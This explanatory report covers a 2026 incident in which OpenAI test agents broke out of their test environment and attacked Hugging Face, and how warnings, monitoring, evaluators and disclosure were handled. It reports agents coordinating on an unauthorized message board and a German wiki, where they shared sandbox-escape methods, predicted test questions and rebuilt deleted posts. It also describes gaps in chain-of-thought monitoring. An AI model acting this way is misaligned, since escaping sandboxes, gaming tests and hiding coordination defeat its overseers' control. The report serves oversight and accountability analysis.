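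OpenAI's reply appears in a Chinese account of the same story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company was committed to security, took any report or concern seriously and had internal channels for raising security problems. He also said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and recognized it needed to improve its practices faster. In that account, he did not dispute the emails or explain what the executives had done about them.

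The two employees told the Times that colleagues had been raising similar concerns for months. Staff had asked, for example, whether software OpenAI used to manage daily security work had flaws. The two employees said the company ignored such questions or acted too slowly.

OpenAI's own investigation partly supports them on the substance. The company had built *chain-of-thought monitors*, which read the reasoning a model writes while it works and flag signs of dangerous behaviour. These monitors covered many of its largest training runs, but not the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. Even so, the company now agrees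 that a gap in monitoring during tests contributed to the breach.

As reported, the emails were about monitoring in general and may have concerned different tests, so the match does not prove that the executives ignored a specific prediction of the breach. A company with thousands of employees gets many warnings, and some will look like predictions after any accident. Judging the executives fairly would require knowing how many similar warnings they received and how many were mistaken.

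OpenAI staff had complained about other kinds of security for much longer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said that employees had warned since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain the company's secrets. Employees raised this with top leaders and the board, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. An OpenAI spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job".

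Those complaints were about spies and thieves rather than AI failures, so they show how leaders responded to warnings but not how staff handled a misbehaving agent. Both news accounts also rely heavily on people who were dissatisfied enough to talk to reporters, and an employee whose warning led to a quick fix would have had less reason to do so.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

Executives received the emails but put the schedule first. The late-May sighting apparently either never reached the leaders who handled the July takeover or reached them in a form that meant nothing to them.

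The best-supported explanation for what happened to the sighting is that the information was passed only partway through the company. OpenAI largely accepts this, acknowledging weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. It says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories for safety or security incidents. Recognizing such behaviour can require people from several specialist teams.

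At least one of the gaps was probably between staff and their own leaders, so "stuck between teams" may not be quite the right description. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it eight days later. The two groups presumably belong to the same part of the company or work closely together. A meeting between the security and alignment teams would not necessarily have closed this gap.

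Warnings can easily get lost without anyone being afraid. Suppose a warning has to pass through three people before it reaches someone who can stop a test, and each person passes it on 70% of the time. The chance that it arrives is

$$0.7^3 \approx 0.34$$

If there are two separate warnings, the chance that neither arrives is

$$(1 - 0.34)^2 \approx 0.43$$

A company of fairly conscientious people would therefore lose both warnings more than 40% of the time. With only two people in the chain, it would lose both about a quarter of the time. The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two warnings take independent routes. If both go to the same overworked manager, the chance of losing both is higher. So the loss of the May and June warnings is not, by itself, strong evidence of a bad error climate.

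People must also recognize a warning before they can pass it on. The on-call staff on 27 June may not have recognized one, because they saw the hacking in a test designed to provoke it. If so, they investigated, reached the wrong conclusion and had no apparent reason to alert anyone senior, which is different from withholding a warning.

Schedule pressure is the best-documented explanation for what happened to the emails, because the executives gave it as their reason. There was a precedent in 2024, when, according to Sun Journal, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol so that GPT-4 Omni could launch in May. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the model before that testing began.

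It is less clear that the schedule explains the decisions of June and July. The quick restart on 7 July looks hurried, but the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it had no launch date to meet. Staff may still have wanted results for other models or had research deadlines of their own. They may also have believed that they had fixed the problem. They had found a flaw, blocked it and reported it to the software's maker within about a day, which is a good response to an ordinary break-in.

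Futility and schedule pressure are hard to separate as explanations, because employees learn that warnings change nothing when an executive puts the schedule first. The two employees' account fits this explanation well. If the people who saw the message board in late May had heard about the emails, they might have decided that a warning would waste their time, but no published evidence shows that they had heard or that they thought this way.

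Researchers outside the company also had discouraging experiences. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, disparaged the lengths the researchers had gone to, though he later apologized and the company paid them $6,500. In September, a report from a researcher at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, made no progress through the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly. Both cases came after the May sighting and involved software flaws, so they cannot explain anyone's silence about the agents, but they suggest that getting a response from OpenAI could depend on knowing whom to contact.

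Warnings sometimes changed decisions. In late September, after researchers raised safety concerns, OpenAI announced that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. This gave employees a reason to think that speaking up could work, although the decision came only after a breach that had drawn worldwide attention.

Fear is the hardest explanation to assess from the available evidence. It did not silence everyone, since two employees emailed top executives and others went to the board. But people who are too afraid to report a problem leave no emails for journalists to find, so the published record overrepresents those who spoke up. The auditors in the earlier experiment were less willing to report a colleague's error in a blame climate, and the team that saw the agent in May could have felt the same reluctance, since it may have been looking at somebody else's training run. *OpenAI Fires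 Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, but the dismissals came too late to affect anyone in May or June.

OpenAI could resolve much of this by asking the late-May team what it thought it had seen, whom it told and what it expected to happen. Internal messages from the time would be better evidence than memories, since everyone involved now knows the outcome. The company has said it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. An anonymous survey of staff across several developers would help show whether OpenAI is unusual, especially if the questions were about the last failure each person saw rather than whether they would feel safe reporting one.

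### The 2024 letter and formal reporting channels

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign agreements not to disparage the company or risk losing equity they had already earned, which gave them a financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI said it would drop the most restrictive terms. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up such agreements, create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, accept open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

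The letter contained few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* offers one possible explanation, that the signatories' agreements prevented them from saying more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Readers could not tell whether the signatories knew little or were holding back.

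OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy later that year. Staff can go to a manager, to the human resources, legal or compliance teams, or to a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, and the policy forbids retaliation. Anthropic addresses some of the same issues in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments. The October 2024 version promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it, or to the board if the report concerned that executive. It also ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google's code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind employees, prohibits retaliation and offers a helpline for anonymous reports.

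The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, has criticized developers for keeping their whistleblowing policies private. When the group began campaigning on this in 2025, OpenAI was the only leading developer to have published its full policy. The group also wants companies to publish figures on how well their reporting channels work, including the number of reports, their outcomes and any complaints of retaliation.

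Figures on the number of past reports and their outcomes would help an engineer decide whether to report, because a promise alone gives little basis for estimating the chance of being punished or of someone acting on the report. The outcomes would be more useful than the number of reports.

Even a well-run hotline might not have caught the May sighting. Companies design these channels mainly for allegations of wrongdoing, such as fraud, harassment or a broken safety commitment. An engineer who sees an agent leave an odd note on a server has no one to accuse. Reporting it to the compliance team would feel disproportionate, and a lawyer reading the report might not realize it mattered. Anonymity would offer little protection if only a few people could have seen the logs.

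The two employees who emailed executives already had the attention of people with the power to act, so a hotline would have added little unless it reached someone who could overrule those executives. At OpenAI that would probably be the board, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety practices. But according to AsiaOne, employees had already taken other security concerns to the board, and some of them left unconvinced that security came first.

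### OpenAI's new rules for escalating warnings

After the breach, OpenAI began writing rules for handling the kind of observation that had gone missing. Its technical report describes a list, graded by severity, of behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. The rules will also specify which teams must respond, who can halt a test and who must approve restarting it.

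OpenAI has also connected its chain-of-thought monitors to automatic alerts. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had already found agents using an unauthorized message board, but they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it unless they could show that nothing was wrong.

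The rule could also make it easier for a nervous employee to act. Someone who halts an expensive test on their own judgement may have to justify the delay to the colleagues who needed the results, but they have much less to explain if the rules require the halt. However, false alarms will stop useful work, and if there are many, responders will be tempted to declare alerts false as quickly as they can. OpenAI wants software to eventually shut down severe cases by itself, which would remove that temptation but make the monitors' mistakes more damaging.

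The 30-minute rule might not have applied to the 27 June alert, because the alert came from an ordinary security tool and the chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the test. OpenAI now requires these monitors for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

While centralizing its response to incidents, OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved the work on biology and cybersecurity into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives one argument for the change, which is that people can file warnings with a central team and nobody acts on them. The two changes are compatible if specialists close to the models spot problems and a central group has the authority to stop tests. The danger is that specialists on the building teams also share those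 teams' deadlines, and the emails suggest that people can put deadlines ahead of concerns about risk.

The late-May sighting came from people, and OpenAI says the new procedure will cover what employees notice as well as automated alerts. The list of behaviours may help most with employee reports, much as hospital staff reliably reported the patient falls they had learned to look for. An engineer who has read that unauthorized coordination between agents requires escalation is more likely to recognize a note on a server as an example of it. The list will be less useful for kinds of failure that nobody at OpenAI has thought to include.

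## How candid red teams and outside evaluators can be

Most employees who might use OpenAI's new escalation rules would come across a failure while doing other work. Red teams and outside evaluators have the job of looking for failures, so they aren't admitting fault when they report one.

Testers also face other pressures. The developer usually decides which models testers can examine and for how long. People may then argue over whether a finding is severe enough to delay a release, which managers need to hear about it, and how much the public can know. A tester could report every failure they found and still mislead readers, for example if they saw only the finished model or agreed to call a severe problem moderate.

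Checking other people's work for a living doesn't make someone immune to a bad error climate, either, as the experiment with German auditors showed.

### What the developer controls

Scope probably matters most, because nobody can report a failure in a system they never saw. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since it wanted to work inside AI companies when it published the paper. But the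 argument fits the facts, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype with no planned release.

Contracts limit what evaluators can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with organizations that test models before release. These evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Confidential information includes the outputs of models that are not yet public, the evaluator's own results from those models, and the terms of the contract. In one excerpt, most of these duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

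Under these terms, a model counts as non-public until its release, so an evaluator can more easily publish mild criticism of a model that OpenAI releases than the findings that persuaded OpenAI to withhold one. If evaluators working under such terms had found serious problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, they would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish them.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how a developer can control investigators' time, scope and publication. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit to its premises for the investigators, who came from METR and Redwood Research. It then invited them back twice, once to answer their questions and once to give them a fuller set of transcripts. The scope excluded OpenAI's response to the breach and its planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed the investigators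 to publish only 30 direct quotes from the models' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

None of this shows that OpenAI suppressed a finding. According to METR's published report, OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report notes. The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. But they knew while drafting that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, and they admitted that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter. The investigators had a decent reason for tact, because a harsh report might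 mean that no outsider gets to investigate the next breach.

The developer's choice of whom to invite back can also bias results without anyone softening a judgement. Suppose developers employ ten strict evaluators and ten lenient ones, all of them honest, and each year renew 70% of the strict evaluators' contracts and 90% of the lenient ones'. After three years, the numbers left are

$$10 \times 0.7^3 \approx 3.4 \quad \text{and} \quad 10 \times 0.9^3 \approx 7.3$$

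In this example, which uses invented figures, the strict evaluators' share has fallen from a half to about a third. The effect does not depend on paying for favorable findings. OpenAI says that it never makes payment contingent on results, but a developer could keep that promise and still invite back only the evaluators it found agreeable.

In-house red teams depend on the developer even more, because it decides on their promotions and can dismiss them. People also move between in-house and outside work, and an outside evaluator who hopes to join a developer may not want to embarrass it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced a new group of evaluators in November 2026, lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules.

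### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, in which Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, also tested whether models behave as intended. Wang helped lead the company's work on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity.

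When The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, the researchers published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

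OpenAI gave slightly more detail to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company alleged a pattern of misconduct by the three dismissed employees, including multiple violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

Korbak does make that link. He says OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still working out its internal policies. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood, and that the investigation required close contact with outsiders to build trust.

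Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable so that monitors can check it. The letter says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

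Wang says that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access so that she could help with recruiting, and that the IT department did not remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. According to Wang, the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

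The three also deny leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra models that might make them harder to monitor. They say the article harmed their work. There were also rumours at the company about a memo shared at board level, which the three say nobody ever raised with them.

OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the three broke, what information they mishandled, who received it or whether any harm followed. It has not published the investigation's findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether it accused all three of similar conduct or whether their managers had approved any of it. A company may say little about a dismissal because of privacy, confidentiality or a possible lawsuit, but saying little would also protect a company that had acted unfairly.

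Each side could be partly right. Someone can work on safety in good faith and still break a rule about confidential information, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more eagerly against people who have become inconvenient. The accounts conflict most directly over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the relevant rules and the dates it adopted them, without revealing what anyone shared.

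If Wang's account is complete, OpenAI dismissed someone for an honest mistake that she reported at once, and error management depends on such reports. But OpenAI alleges several violations, so the account may be incomplete. Neither side is neutral, since the three have their reputations to defend and OpenAI had just promised the public more outside scrutiny.

OpenAI staff had seen something similar in 2024, when the company dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was not clear what the two had leaked. Employees would have learned little from either case about where the limits were.

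### How a justified dismissal can silence others

The letter warns that the dismissals, and what people said about them inside and outside the company, have made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now get someone fired, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed.

This could happen even if all three dismissals were deserved. Imagine a scale from 0, for telling an outside evaluator nothing, to 100, for telling them everything. The company punishes anyone who goes past some point on the scale, but employees have only an estimate of where that point is. Call the estimate *m* and its standard deviation *σ*. If employees will accept a 5% chance of crossing the line, and their uncertainty follows a normal curve, the most they will share is

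$$x = m - 1.645\sigma$$

If employees estimate the line at 50 with a standard deviation of 5, they share up to about 42. Suppose the company then dismisses a colleague who shared up to 90, but gives no reason. Employees may still guess that the line is around 50, but they are much less sure. If the standard deviation rises to 20, they share only up to about 17. If they had known that the colleague went to 90, they would have had no reason to change their behaviour.

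A strict rule that employees understand can therefore allow more candour than a lenient one they don't. If the company lowered the line to 40 but explained it well enough to cut the standard deviation to 2, employees would share up to about 37. Clear rules from OpenAI on how employees may work with outside safety organizations, as requested in the letter, would help even if they were tighter than before.

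The effect inside OpenAI may be smaller than it looks from outside. Forlini reports that the company also responded with an internal memo, so employees may know more than the public does. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy also covers AI safety concerns separately from misconduct, but it does not obviously help someone in Korbak's position, who was talking to evaluators as part of an assignment rather than raising a concern.

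So far the evidence of a chilling effect is mostly testimony from people who no longer work at OpenAI. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was to expect the same if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Fortune (2024) had earlier reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. But according to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development, so some employees had been willing to speak out in a large group.

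Better evidence would compare what employees did before and after 1 October. A drop in contact with evaluators would be useful evidence only if the rules plainly permit that contact, because if OpenAI is right, some of the earlier contact broke its rules and ought to stop. Evaluators could record how many approved employees they asked to interview, how many declined and how long the rest took to agree. Independent experts could also rescore red-team findings from before and after that date, without knowing which were which, to see whether testers had begun rating similar failures as less severe.

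These figures would need a comparison group, such as testers at another developer or OpenAI staff who never work with outsiders. OpenAI's lawyers also have reason to tell people to say less, because of the federal and state investigations of the Hugging Face breach. If candour fell only among staff who deal with evaluators, the dismissals would be a more plausible cause than legal advice, though there could still be other causes.

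### Evaluators' access after the dismissals

On 12 September, before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The letter's first recommendation was that OpenAI keep this promise. The three feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR or to give evaluators much narrower access.

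On 22 October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which described gaps in how OpenAI had been monitoring its own agents in July. OpenAI kept working with METR, and on 16 November it announced agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

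But the access is narrower than the September promise. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve each of them in advance and decides on any request for more access.

The table compares the Transluce agreement with the earlier terms.

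| | Sample contracts, 2025 | Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Transluce pilot, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | OpenAI offers it to all evaluators, and some decline | None, apart from free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing |
| Control over publication | OpenAI must approve in writing | OpenAI could redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
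| Results on unreleased models | Confidential unless OpenAI agrees | The public report discussed an internal model | Transluce cannot publish them |
| Freedom to explain limits | The contract's terms are confidential | Investigators could describe the main terms and say whether important redactions remained unexplained | Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

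Evaluators' biggest gain is the freedom to explain what they could not do. A reader who knows that OpenAI refused a request can discount the findings accordingly, which was much harder when the terms were secret. The rule on unreleased models is a step back from the August investigation, although the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions publicly an essential part of the deal. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't request removals just because a finding is unfavourable.

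Apollo's terms for talking to employees are more restrictive. Its staff can hold substantive conversations only with people OpenAI has approved, and they must involve OpenAI first if anyone else approaches them. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

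The confirmation rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But together the two rules make the evaluators poorly suited to hearing concerns in confidence. NASA removes pilots' names before anyone at the aviation regulator can see their reports, whereas an OpenAI employee without approval cannot discuss a problem with Apollo until OpenAI knows about the conversation. An employee who saw an agent on the message board in May and feared their manager's reaction would gain little from Apollo's presence.

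In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four outside evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who "tell you what you're missing", and that none can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside experts, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

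Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be excellent, but on these terms it isn't an independent audit.

The dismissals don't fully explain the gap between Altman's promise and the pilot, because some of the restrictions came earlier. On 22 September, more than a week before the dismissals, OpenAI published principles that gave developers time to fix problems before evaluators published them and let developers request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Altman may have promised more than the company's security and legal staff would accept. The rules about employees are more closely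 related to the dispute with Korbak, but without a draft from September, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the dismissals changed them.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had promised to host evaluators with employee-level access before Altman made his pledge. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is a better guide to candour than that promise. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report Anthropic issued in February, using some material that was not public, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

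METR has therefore published unwelcome findings about both companies. In Anthropic's case it disputed the company's reasoning about risk, which may be harder for a developer to accept than a list of flaws it can fix. These cases are reassuring, but they are weaker evidence about any findings that weren't published. An organization with an established reputation may also be able to risk a disagreement that a small new evaluator could not.

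### Protecting testers who have no contract

Many people test AI models without an invitation, through ordinary accounts. They can publish their findings without the developer's approval. But a developer's terms of service often forbid what testers have to do, such as trying to make a model produce dangerous instructions. The developer could suspend a tester's account or, in principle, sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two *safe harbours*, which are rules that remove or reduce penalties for people who act in good faith and meet certain conditions. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour would protect testers from losing their accounts. Developers could let independent bodies such as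 universities vouch for researchers, or commit to an independent review when a suspended researcher appeals.

Technical protection against suspension may matter more in practice than legal protection. Lawsuits are unlikely, but a developer can suspend an account in seconds, and a researcher who loses access halfway through a study may never finish it. Involving an independent body also prevents a developer from protecting only the testers it likes, the same problem that arises when it renews only agreeable evaluators' contracts.

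A later paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), covers what happens after a tester finds a flaw. It recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for sending reports to every developer whose models may have the same flaw. Such a system might have helped the Objective-See researcher whose report to OpenAI stalled until he contacted people he knew.

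Developers object mainly on security grounds. A company that sees an account asking for help with malware cannot easily tell whether the user is a researcher or a criminal posing as one. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards can also help attackers before the developer has a fix. The proposals address some of these concerns by protecting only testers who follow disclosure rules. Independent vetting would identify some researchers in advance, though it would slow down testers without institutional backing.

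Testers acting in good faith can still cause accidents. After incidents during cybersecurity tests of its Claude models in 2026, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside organizations from running such tests on unreleased models. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, the tests have resumed with new requirements for outside testers. Evaluators sometimes remove a model's safeguards for such tests, so a careless test can harm people who never agreed to take part. A sensible safe harbour would require testers to isolate dangerous experiments and to stop when something goes wrong.

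Confidentiality is a much stronger objection to protecting evaluators inside a company, who may read source code, unreleased research and private discussions, than to protecting people who test public models and see only what any customer can see. OpenAI argues that sharing such internal material requires non-disclosure agreements and strict security. Letting the developer review a report before publication, within a time limit, would meet part of that concern without allowing endless delay. An independent reviewer could decide whether a disputed passage is a trade secret or only embarrassing.

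Both safe harbours cover only testers outside the company, so neither would have protected Korbak, Balesni or Wang. Even an evaluator with full legal protection depends on employees who are willing to explain a log or suggest which test to ask for. The closest equivalent for those employees would be written permission, given before the work starts, that states what they may share and with whom, and promises that they will not lose their jobs over an honest mistake within those limits.

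## Why AI companies disclose or withhold incidents

An evaluator under contract can publish only what the contract allows, and an employee who reports a failure internally usually leaves the next step to managers. The company therefore decides whether the public hears about most AI incidents. Bad publicity can drive away customers and invite lawsuits, so the company has reason to say nothing. Economists have nevertheless argued that companies should often volunteer bad news, and the weak point in their argument helps explain what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

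### When silence looks like bad news

Suppose five companies have safety records that would lose them 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points of trust if outsiders saw them. Outsiders know the five records but not which company has which. If all five companies keep quiet, outsiders assume each has the average record, 50. The companies at 0 and 25 would do better to publish. The three that are still silent now average 75, so the company at 50 publishes too, and then the one at 75. Only the worst company is left, and outsiders can work out its record from its silence.

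Economists call this process *unravelling*. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reviews the research on it. Classical models predict that companies will tend to disclose, but commercial secrets, worries about reputation, uncertainty and managers' own interests can interrupt the process. Studies of real companies suggest that managers sometimes delay bad news or release it selectively.

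The argument fails at its first step for AI incidents because outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. A company that had no incident is also silent, and it can't easily prove that nothing happened.

Suppose that one company in five has an incident. A known incident costs the company 100, and getting caught hiding one costs another 80. If every company stays silent, outsiders can't tell which of them had the incident, so they trust each one a little less, at a cost of a fifth of 100, or 20. The company with the incident can disclose it and pay 100. If it stays silent, and *e* is the chance that outsiders find out anyway, it should expect to pay

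$$(1 - e) \times 20 + e \times 180 = 20 + 160e$$

This is more than 100 only when *e* is above one half. Below that, a company that cares only about its reputation will keep quiet. (The threshold rises slightly, to about 53%, if outsiders also become more trusting of the companies that nobody has caught.)

Silence also shifts most of the loss onto companies that had no incident. If nobody finds out, the company with the incident loses 20 instead of 100, and the other four lose 80 between them. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes incident sharing as a collective action problem for a similar reason. Each developer fears that disclosure will hurt its reputation, especially if it can't trust competitors to share similar incidents. The paper, two of whose authors worked at OpenAI, proposes that developers could report anonymously to a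 trusted third party until regulators require disclosure.

The threshold of one half depends on how suspicious outsiders are of silence.

| Share of silent companies that outsiders think are hiding an incident | Cost of silence if nobody finds out | Disclosure pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56% |
| One in five | 20 | 50% |
| Half | 50 | 38% |
| Four in five | 80 | 20% |
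| All | 100 | 0% |

In the unravelling argument, outsiders assume that a silent company is hiding an incident, so it gains nothing by staying silent. But if companies usually disclose their incidents, outsiders take silence as a sign that nothing happened, and a company that hides an incident benefits more. A rival's disclosure can therefore encourage a company to disclose, if outsiders conclude that incidents are common, or to hide its incidents, if they conclude that companies are honest.

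This assumes that the company knows about its own incident. If it never looked, and outsiders accept that it didn't know, it loses 100 rather than 180 when the incident is exposed. With an even chance of exposure, the company loses an average of 60 from an incident it hasn't discovered and 100 from one it has, whether or not it discloses. On reputation alone, it is better off not looking, like the engineer who avoids reading the logs. A company that searches its records must expect some other benefit, such as fixing the flaw before it causes something worse, or think that outsiders will no longer accept ignorance as an excuse.

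### Research finding or security incident

On 24 May 2026, an OpenAI agent made its first successful post on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Agents then wrote roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and used the wiki to share answers. Some tried to predict upcoming questions, and others shared methods for getting out of their sandboxes, including disguising blocked requests as legitimate traffic.

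A moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them, and the agents responded by making backup pages. On 21 June, someone using addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site the way a person would. The posting stopped the next day.

The public first heard about those visits on 4 September, 75 days after they began. Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers, in a team led by the Nightingale Collective, had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and given their findings to Reuters. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept the episode hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed what it now calls the "wiki incident".

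OpenAI explained that it had classified the two incidents differently. It said that "we have treated misalignment largely as a research question", where misalignment means a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend. Research findings go into papers and system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and behaviour. OpenAI saw the wiki posts as another example of behaviour it had already described in such documents. The Hugging Face breach affected the security of two companies, so it went to the security team, which followed a conventional incident procedure. OpenAI announced the breach a day after confirming that its models were involved.

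The label determines what happens by default. A security team expects to notify the people affected and to announce a serious breach quickly. A research team publishes when it has something to report, and it can describe a behaviour in general terms without giving a date or naming the website where it happened. The wiki incident could have stayed out of the news without anyone at OpenAI ordering a cover-up, simply because staff added it to a list of examples for the next system card.

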